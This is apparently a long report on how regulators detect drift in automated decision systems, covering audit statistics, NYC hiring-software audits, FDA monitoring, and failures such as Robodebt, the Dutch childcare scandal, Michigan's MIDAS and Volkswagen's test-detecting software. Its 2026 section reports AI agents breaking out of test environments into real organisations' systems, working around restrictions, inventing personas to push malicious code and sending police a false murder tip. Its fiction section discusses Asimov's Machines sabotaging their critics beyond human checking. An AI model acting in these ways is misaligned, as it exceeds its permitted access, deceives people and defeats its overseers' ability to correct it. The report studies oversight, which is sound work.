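- Each right decision subtracts 1 point, but the score never falls below zero.
- If the score reaches 65, the regulator investigates.

The points reflect how strongly each result favours a 10% error rate over a 5% one. A wrong decision is twice as likely at the higher rate, while a right one is only slightly less likely (90% against 95%). On a logarithmic scale, one wrong decision therefore counts as much as about 13 right ones.

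At a 5% error rate, the score loses 0.3 points per file on average, so it keeps falling back towards zero. At 10% it gains 0.4 points per file. With the limit at 65, the chart takes about 130 files on average, or 13 weeks, to detect the doubling. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm about once every 2,000 files, or every four years. Larger changes take fewer files to detect, typically under 40 if the error rate jumped to 20%.

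The regulator could set a lower limit to catch drift earlier, but this would cause more false alarms. It can't run the chart without a benchmark, because the points are calculated from the 5% and 10% figures. It also needs the right answers fairly soon. If each answer takes a year to arrive, detection takes 65 weeks instead of 13.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried to make outside audits routine. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tools, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls Local Law 144 the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial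 algorithms.

The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8. An auditor who repeats this every year can notice a growing gap between men and women. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks suitable people, so a ratio of 1 would stay the same if the tool became equally bad at judging everyone.

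Most employers have published no audit of their hiring software. *Null Compliance* reports that students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report had said that over 98% of these companies used hiring software.

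Some of the companies with no posted audit may not have broken the law, because much hiring software doesn't rank or reject anyone, and the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city interprets this to mean that the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, the most important one, or one that overrides other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and they don't have to tell the city if they decide the tools don't. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law, has no such tool, or interpreted "most important" in its own favour.

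New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poorly handled complaints and inaccurate checks. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one possible breach. The comptroller's auditors found 17 possible breaches that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

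The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble finding breaches when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. It also notes that job applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. Enforcement mostly began with complaints, which these applicants had no reason to make.

All of these findings concern paperwork. Even if every employer published a correct audit on time, the department would have selection ratios but no standard for when a tool had become unacceptable, and no information about rejected applicants who should have got the job. A later law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), requires a broader study and a public report on how these tools affect employees.

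### Medical AI after approval in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts with a better benchmark than most regulators. Before it authorises a medical device that uses AI, the manufacturer normally has to show how well the device performs on test cases with known answers. By 2025, the agency had authorised more than a thousand such devices.

The FDA knows much less about how devices perform once they are in use. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days. That works when a pump stops, but software that reads scans can go from missing 5% of tumours to missing 8% without obviously malfunctioning on any particular day. A patient whose tumour it missed may not find out for years, and her doctor may never connect the late diagnosis with the software.

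In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure how well AI devices perform in everyday use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. It noted that developers mostly test devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which don't predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change. The request created no new duties for manufacturers.

In medicine, treatment can also make accurate software look inaccurate. Suppose software warns that a patient will develop a dangerous infection, and the doctor gives antibiotics in time. The infection never appears, so the warning looks like a false alarm. Excluding treated patients doesn't solve this, because those who remain are mostly the ones the software rated low-risk. FDA statisticians and academic colleagues have developed a version of the CUSUM chart for this situation, but it works only under certain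 assumptions about which patients doctors choose to treat, and those assumptions also need checking.

The FDA lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on some future updates and the tests each update must pass. This makes it easier to correct drift, since the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for every change. It also gives the FDA a written benchmark for each update. But the manufacturer still has to notice that an update is needed, and hospitals usually hold the patient records that would show that need.

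### What British regulators can and cannot do

At least 13 British regulators have duties that touch on AI, but none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that this arrangement leaves people without protection. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, describes the law as patchy and confused, and criticises it for letting powerful developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

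The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three regulators in February. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), shows how unequal their resources are. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said it had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had received £17.1 million a year since 2012. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described this as a 35% cut over ten years and expected only a small increase in the coming year.

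Stephenson said that in discrimination cases, her commission lacked capacity more than legal powers. It can demand the data behind a system if it suspects discrimination. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, also thought his office had enough powers. The Data (Use and Access) Act will let it compel witnesses and require companies to pay for technical reports by outside experts. These powers would improve access and ease the shortage of skilled staff, but the office still has to decide which companies to examine.

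The Joint Committee on Human Rights was less satisfied. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of its findings, it objects that regulators can't test systems before release or block dangerous ones. Some areas also have no obvious regulator. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness said education regulators have no explicit responsibility for technology in schools. Stephenson named social security as another weak spot. She said the tax authority, HMRC, had used automated checks to find people claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and that in 63% of cases the person hadn't left permanently.

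The committee proposes a new law with a single independent regulator. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and the regulator could take systems off the market. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations, which the government had two months to answer. Prior approval could stop a system that is bad from the start and give the regulator a record of what the provider promised. But drift happens after approval, so the proposed duty to monitor systems in use matters more for detecting it. A regulator that spent most of its staff time on approvals could end up in the FDA's position, knowing a great deal about each system at release but less about how it works afterward.

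### Whether access and staff would be enough

New York provides the best evidence for a practical solution. The comptroller's auditors and the city's department examined the same 32 companies under the same law, and the auditors found 17 times as many possible breaches. They did this by looking more closely, without first having to settle what the public interest is. The samples needed are also manageable, since one official with the right 150 files could probably tell within two weeks whether errors in the small group had doubled. On this view, regulators mostly need the power to demand files, a way to identify groups, and a few people who can do the calculation.

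This argument seems right wherever the law supplies a correct answer for each case. It is less convincing for drift that leaves each decision legally correct, such as when an income limit becomes outdated. Reviewing more files and hiring better statisticians won't reveal this drift if the benchmark counts only legal errors.

Stephenson told the committee that a Home Office report on the police national database's face-matching algorithm had found false match rates of up to 9.9% for Black women. The regulators had this figure, but an error rate doesn't establish what the police should do unless someone has already decided how many false matches are too many. A legislature could set such a limit with little effort, but it may prefer not to because a published limit would make its own agencies' failures easy to prove.

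A regulator's willingness to act is harder to measure than its staff numbers, and an agency with a frozen budget may look timid when it is only overstretched. But a lack of money can't explain all inaction. British police first used live facial recognition in 2016, and Stephenson said that the government was only now looking into regulating it. The police were using the cameras in public streets, so regulators didn't need better access to discover them.

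The benchmark seems to deserve attention first among the five conditions, because it determines which data a regulator should demand and which staff it needs. Without a benchmark, a regulator that meets the other four conditions can collect many accurate numbers that nobody has to act on. Independence comes next, because a regulator that can't risk offending a ministry will find reasons not to collect the numbers at all.

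On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. Participating data protection authorities will use their existing powers to examine software that screens candidates, including AI tools. They will concentrate on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the right of access to personal data, so they will mainly learn whether employers respect these rights, not whether the software has become worse at choosing people. But if many authorities ask employers the same questions and keep the answers, they will have a baseline to compare with a later round. Participation is voluntary, so there may be no baseline for the countries whose regulators are least inclined to investigate.

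## Who noticed past failures, and how long it took

In five well-documented failures, someone other than the regulator noticed first. Three involved public benefits, one involved car emissions, and the most recent involved AI agents in 2026. Noticing a failure often took less time than stopping it. Australia and the Netherlands took years to stop practices that people had already told them were wrong.

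### Robodebt in Australia

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, pays income support according to what a person earns each fortnight. In July 2016, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, launched an online system to recover overpayments, which became known as Robodebt. The system compared the income people had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, it spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

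Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing while claiming support for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, even though her tax record and her claims are both correct.

Before 2016, staff investigated these mismatches and could ask an employer for payslips. Under the online system, the person who got the letter had to do that work, and sometimes needed payslips from several years earlier. Anyone could still ask for a review or appeal to a tribunal, but they first had to suspect that the government's figure was wrong.

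Some officials had doubts before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who was concerned in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Her director agreed but felt pressure to move quickly. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

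The public noticed soon after the launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies but can only recommend changes, told Parliament of 331 complaints made about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. The office opened an investigation in January 2017 and published its findings on 10 April, nine months after the online system began.

The investigation was quick, but it missed the main fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) says the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, criticised the system's usability, transparency and planning. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported that he also found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt". That was true if someone entered the right income for each fortnight, but not if the system had to use average income instead. Glenn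 left open whether averaging was lawful.

The department had not given the Ombudsman all the relevant information. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, examined Robodebt in 2022 and 2023 and heard that officials had withheld key documents about the scheme's possible illegality from him (The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman*, 2023). Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined the conduct of individual officials. It concluded in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to. She had left the 2014 legal advice out of the reply to his first request and made statements she knew to be misleading in the second. The anti-corruption commission did not refer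 her to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence for a criminal case (Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public*).

Misleading replies don't fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. The Royal Commission thought that doubts about the scheme's lawfulness should have been obvious to Glenn, and criticised the decision not to seek outside legal advice. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the commission found that his report had given Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy". The legal question could also be answered without access to the department's files. In March 2017, a month before Glenn reported, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at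 that level.

Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) checked whether the department had carried out the office's eight recommendations, and was pleased to find "significant progress". But the recommendations concerned usability, transparency and fairness, so the department could make progress on all eight while still collecting unlawful debts. The office had access, staff and formal independence, but it measured the scheme against the wrong benchmark.

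Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid brought test cases, and in November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and conceded one of the cases in the Federal Court. This was three years and four months after the launch, and about five years after the first legal advice. By then, the scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. Refunds began in 2020.

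### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays working parents part of the cost of childcare, and the tax authority checks their claims. For years, it treated minor mistakes, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials often denied payment plans to those they labelled fraudsters.

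From 2013, a risk-scoring model helped choose which claims to check. It was trained on earlier cases and counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand before deciding, but the model didn't show them why it had flagged a claim, and a rule made almost any defect in a claim expensive for the parent.

The model caused only part of the harm. Fraud investigators also targeted whole groups of parents on their own initiative, and in 2014 they stopped payments to hundreds of families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Better review of the scores would not have helped these families, because investigators, not the model, had selected them.

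The families noticed immediately because their money stopped. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, spent years trying to obtain their files and find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families in August 2017 and recommended compensation. Earlier that year, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had written in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Managers did not follow her advice, and Parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

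Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began reporting the story in 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers until documents came out. The courts were slower to act. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, had long upheld the demand for full repayment and changed course only in October 2019. Until then, a parent could lose at every level of human review because the reviewers all applied the same harsh reading of the law.

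The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens investigated the use of nationality in 2019, when the affair was already in the news. In July 2020, it found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in the risk model. The tax authority should have deleted data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but still held them for about 1.4 million people in 2018. An inspector could have found this breach years earlier by checking the database, without knowing about the families in Eindhoven. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

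The government had resigned that January over the affair. More than six years had passed since the Eindhoven families lost their payments, and working out compensation for tens of thousands of parents took much longer.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan used its MIDAS program to identify fraud and set penalties from October 2013. The computer issued some findings alone and referred others to an investigator. The state later re-examined 62,784 findings from this period that claimants had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for the two groups:

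| How the agency reached its finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial state review that found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In most of the reversals, claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The fraud finding was wrong, though the agency could still have asked for the overpayment back.

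The difference between 85% and 44% looks like strong evidence for human review. If investigators received the same mix of accusations as the computer handled alone, 85 of every 100 were wrong. For only 44% of the remaining accusations to be wrong, the investigators must have dropped at least 73 of those 85, or about 86%. Reviewers in most of the experiments did worse than that.

But the agency didn't assign cases at random. It may have referred stronger cases to investigators, who then had fewer errors to catch. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many accusations the investigators dropped, but the published figures cover only those they let stand.

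Investigators missed many errors. By May 2017, the agency had re-examined 14,454 findings that had involved staff to some extent, and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had used wages averaged over a quarter as evidence that someone had worked while claiming benefits, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). This is similar to Robodebt's mistake. An investigator could check the sums, follow the agency's method and still accuse an innocent person. The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, later disallowed the practice.

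The accused claimants were again the first to notice. A local television station had reported for a year on innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars before the state's Auditor General published an audit in April 2016, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A union and several claimants had also sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency made the most important correction in August 2015, eight months before the audit, when it stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone.

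People MIDAS had already accused waited longer. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for the state to examine the remaining cases after the 93% result. The state finished its review in August 2017, nearly four years after the first findings, and was then refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen used software to deceive a regulator that was already testing its cars, though the software made no decisions about people. From 2008, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official laboratory tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

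The technicians who ran the official tests could do everything correctly, with accurate instruments, and still pass the cars, because the cars were set up to pollute less during a test than on the road. A benefits regulator would have the same problem if an agency's software detected test applications and processed them more carefully than real ones.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2013 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid for the tests, hoping to show that American diesels were clean. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly complied. The results, published in May 2014, did not identify the cause.

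When regulators in California and at the federal Environmental Protection Agency followed up, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that December. California tested the updated cars, found that emissions were still too high, and kept asking for an explanation. The regulators were also prepared to withhold approval for the next year's models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, 16 months after the researchers published and about seven years after the first sales.

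European officials had some warning too. By 2011, the Joint Research Centre had measured diesel cars on the road and found that they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the laboratory limit allowed. The results showed that the official test had become a poor proxy for clean air, but they did not point to Volkswagen, because many manufacturers' cars polluted more outside the laboratory. The EU only began to require road tests for new models in 2017.

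### AI agents in 2026

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The incidents of 2026 are recent evidence of how long unwanted behaviour can go unnoticed, even at the companies that develop the models. The incidents were not automated decisions about benefits or jobs.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, began checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest incident in April. Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access,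 but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection live.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The records of the earliest incident had been available to read for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

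A wider review led to a second set of disclosures on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, worked around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had little real-world impact, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

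One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms.

An Anthropic AI model sent police a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and police say the company told them on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam in the department's records, so no detective wasted time on it, but officers only looked for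 it after Anthropic's call (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). Even a detective who read it would probably have taken it for an ordinary hoax.

When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders can count only the incidents that companies have found and reported. In a test in May, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into websites belonging to three real companies, and Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

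European regulators also learned of the summer's break-ins after the companies had disclosed them. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave documents to the European Commission's AI Office voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

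On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both break-ins happened during testing. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission will have been unable to punish anyone for the incidents, though it had the power to ask about them.

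### Failures that regulators catch early

Scandals are a biased sample of failures. Suppose 100 systems go wrong, regulators quietly correct 90 of them within weeks, and journalists expose the other 10 after several years. Someone who studied only the scandals would conclude that regulators never notice first, although they did so nine times out of ten. The five cases therefore can't establish how often regulators fail, but they are much better evidence of how a failure persists when it isn't caught early.

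Reviewers do sometimes catch problems early, but people mostly hear about these cases when they can see what happened elsewhere without the same intervention. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer's safety evidence was inadequate. Other countries had allowed it, and thousands of children were born there with severe malformations. If every country had refused, few people would know Kelsey's name. She acted before approval, so her success is weak evidence about whether a regulator would notice a product that became harmful later.

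More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models but does not regulate them, recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. The institute found this behaviour in its own tests, without relying on a company to report it. This was only partly an early detection, because the agents had already acted on real websites.

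Amsterdam's welfare algorithm is a clearer example, because the city checked for bias before relying on the system. The city itself, rather than a regulator, found the problem, and it dropped the algorithm after a pilot.

Affected people can also force a correction within days. In August 2020, with exams cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades, which determine university places. About 39% of the grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. Students protested, and Ofqual abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them. Hundreds of thousands of students had received their results on the same morning, and schools had the teachers' grades for comparison. Robodebt letters went to people individually, and recipients couldn't tell from them that thousands of others had the same problem.

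### Delays before and after someone noticed

In the Australian and Dutch cases, most of the delay came after someone had correctly identified the problem. Eight months after Robodebt's online launch, Carney ruled against income averaging, but the government kept using it for another 32 months. In the Uber case, the fine came six years after the drivers complained. Better statistics would have done little to shorten these delays. The ministries were defending a policy, and the ombudsmen who investigated them could not order them to stop.

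Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest break-in by the AI agents, but it stopped its tests on the day it saw the first signs. It had no reason to defend the break-ins as intended, and pausing a test costs far less than refunding hundreds of thousands of people. Routine checks of the records would have made a large difference in this case.

Road tests by outside researchers showed that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The company admitted the cause only after California had repeated the tests and regulators could keep its new cars off the market.

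| Case | Intended purpose | What happened instead | Human review | Who noticed first | What the regulator or watchdog knew, and when | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recover benefit overpayments | Demanded false debts based on average income | Staff stopped checking most mismatches; people could appeal | Officials in 2014, then recipients in 2016 | Ombudsman investigated in January 2017 but did not settle whether averaging was lawful | 3 years 4 months from launch to halt; refunds from 2020 |
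| Dutch childcare benefits | Help with childcare costs and prevent fraud | Reclaimed whole years of benefit over minor mistakes; scored nationality as a risk | Officials checked flagged claims without knowing the reason for the flag | Families and their lawyer, from 2014 | Ombudsman reported in 2017; data protection authority investigated in 2019 and reported in 2020 | About 5 years until the courts changed course; longer for compensation |
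| Michigan | Detect unemployment fraud | Accused tens of thousands of people wrongly | None for 40,195 of the re-examined findings; an investigator for 22,589 | Claimants, then lawyers and local television | State auditor reported in April 2016, after computer-only findings had ended | 22 months to end computer-only findings; nearly 4 years to re-examine past cases |
| Volkswagen | Keep diesel emissions within legal limits | Reduced emissions fully only during official tests | Technicians ran tests that the software recognised | University engineers, in 2013 | US regulators had the road results by May 2014 | About 7 years from first sales to admission; 16 months from publication |
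| Anthropic's AI agents | Complete test tasks without affecting outsiders | Entered real systems and sent police a false tip | Staff could read the records but did not do so in time | Anthropic, in July and September 2026 | EU and US authorities learned from company disclosures | About 3 months to find the earliest break-in; 72 days to find the tip and 81 to tell police |

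## How fiction has portrayed reviewers and overseers of machines

Writers imagined people trying to oversee machines long before any law required it. Four short stories published between 1909 and 1965 and a film from 2026 each give people some way to challenge a machine, then test that method under strain, as a thought experiment would. The outcome depends on the author's assumptions about the machine and the people around it, so those assumptions matter as much as the endings.

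### Complaints that go back to the machine

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) depicts people living alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. The safeguard is a complaints procedure. When strange sighs start to spoil the music, a lecturer called Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which handles repairs. It promises to fix the fault shortly, but the sighs continue. She threatens to go to the Central Committee and learns that it accepts no personal complaints. She has to complain through the repair committee itself, which tells her that her complaint "shall be forwarded in its turn."

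Vashti also asks whether anyone else has complained, and the committee refuses to answer. This does more damage than the delay, because each person knows of one or two faults and only the committee could put them all together. One of her friends, for example, keeps hearing a jarring noise and can't tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside their own head.

People then get used to the faults. Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody, and others stop minding the mouldy fruit and the stinking bathwater. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) connects this to the characters' habit of accepting "good enough" as the standard for everything. Suppose people complain only if the music is at least 5% worse than the month before. If it gets 2% worse every month, nobody complains, but after three years less than half of the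 original quality remains. A regulator who compared each year's results only with the previous year's could miss a similar decline.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the beds eventually stop appearing, and people can't get used to going without sleep. The committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus admits that the apparatus itself needs mending. A famous lecturer asks everyone to be patient with it because it has treated them so well, and his audience applauds. Later the whole Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die.

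In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people fail to notice the Machine's decline partly because nobody understands the whole of it. Its designers left full instructions, but their successors each learned only a portion. People have also given up the means of checking what they hear. The authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, and lecturers are soon content to compile talks about the sea from other talks. Kuno, who has been outside without a permit, recognises the signs that the Machine is failing, but his mother, Vashti, laughs at him.

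Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops* points out that Forster never explains why the Machine fails. The story therefore can't show whether better maintenance would have saved the Machine, but it believably explains why nobody insisted on any.

### Errors that may be deliberate

The overseer in "The Evitable Conflict" has far more authority than Vashti and investigates much harder. The story ends Asimov's (1950) collection *I, Robot*, in which robots must obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids them to harm people. In 2052, four Machines plan the world's economy, one for each region. They have ended unemployment and famine, but Deseret News (2026) describes them as starting to glitch. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, and a food plant in Tientsin is laying off workers.

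In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, asks his head of research to check the Machines. The researcher replies that no human can. Mathematicians designed an artificial brain, used it to design a more complex one, and repeated this until the Machines were ten steps removed from anything a person had worked out. Byerley then shows a Machine its own decision about steel and what actually happened, and asks it to explain the difference. It answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." He can't use one Machine to check another because each treats the others' results as reliable data, so an error in one would spread to all four.

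Byerley also interviews the four regional officials, who all play the problem down. The official for the East says waste is below a tenth of one per cent of turnover. It was nearer a thousandth of one per cent in the Machines' first years, so it may have risen almost a hundredfold, but he considers this normal for a more complicated industry. The official for the Tropics says the forecast of available labour was "a little off", but he can't find the documents.

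Several of the managers involved in the failures turn out to belong to a group that opposes the Machines. Byerley concludes that they are ignoring instructions to discredit the Machines, and plans to outlaw the group. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, disagrees. She thinks the Machines expect some managers to disobey and adjust their instructions to allow for it. On her account, they are causing small failures on purpose so that their opponents lose important jobs, because humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed the Machines. Asimov Reviews summarises her answer as saying that the instability doesn't matter, but she goes further and denies that anything is wrong.

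Both theories predict that the group's members will be present wherever something fails, so finding them there doesn't show which theory is right. The canal's engineer offers a better clue. After a cave-in, his colleagues ran his data through the Machine and concluded that he had miscalculated. He insisted that he had followed the Machine and that its answer had been different the first time. Byerley never asks for a log of that first answer, which would have shown whether the engineer was telling the truth.

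Even if a log cleared the engineer, a reviewer couldn't tell from it whether the Machine had ruined his career for humanity's benefit or had malfunctioned. Calvin relies on the First Law to choose between these explanations, and admits she is guessing. Without that law, the same facts would fit a system that pushes its critics out of their jobs and gives no explanation.

Byerley started with a benchmark he could check, an economy without waste or shortages. Calvin replaces it with the ultimate good of humanity, which she says only the Machines can know. By that standard, no result could count as drift from the public interest. She adds that no one can stop the Machines anyway, because they control the economy. Earlier in the book, she says she thinks Byerley is a robot, in which case the world has no human overseer.

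### Officials who all trust the same record

Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) has many human reviewers. A man returns a copy of Kipling's *Kim* that arrived with half its pages missing, and the book club sends him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped* instead, then bills him for it. According to *Computer makes mistake over a late library book* (2018), a page on which a reader was trying to identify the story, the unpaid bill turns into a charge of kidnapping, which becomes a murder charge when a computer registers that Stevenson is dead.

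In a story that ICT in Education's *Dystopian visions* describes as death by out-of-office reply, a court relies on a computer's record to sentence a customer to death. The governor signs a pardon but leaves out a routing number, so the system returns it to him. The office that could forward it is closed for the holiday weekend.

The officials in between mostly do their jobs properly. Each checks that the record from the previous office is in order and takes the next step. If six officials each had an independent 60% chance of noticing that the charge is absurd, all six would miss it only about 0.4% of the time. If the last five simply trusted the first, the error would get through 40% of the time, and the five extra reviews would add nothing. Parents in the Dutch childcare scandal had a similar problem, because reviewers at every level applied the same harsh reading of the law.

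Anyone who read the customer's first letter would have understood the mistake, so the story depends on the letter not being passed along with the case. The governor fails for a different reason. He knows the man is innocent and has the authority to save him, but his order has to pass through the same system that produced the charge.

ICT in Education gives an everyday example that ended better. Its author tried to book a course with some credit, but the computer rejected the booking. A senior administrator had to use a trick to override the system's rules and get the booking accepted. The governor had no such practical way round the software.

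### Predictions that nobody can test

In Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956), the police arrest people for murders they haven't committed yet. *The Minority Report by Philip K. Dick* (Wilson and Mescallado, 2023) describes how the police unit, Precrime, records and collates the babble of three "precogs", captive people who can see the future. As safeguards, Precrime acts only if at least two precogs agree, and the Army gets a copy of every prediction so that Precrime can't hide one.

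A majority vote of three predictors is right 97.2% of the time if each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. But the precogs' reports in Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" are not independent, because each later report takes the previous one into account. The first predicts that John Anderton, who founded and runs Precrime, will murder Leopold Kaplan, a general he has never met. The second predicts that Anderton will read the first report and decide not to kill Kaplan. The third predicts that Anderton will then discover what Kaplan is planning and kill him after all.

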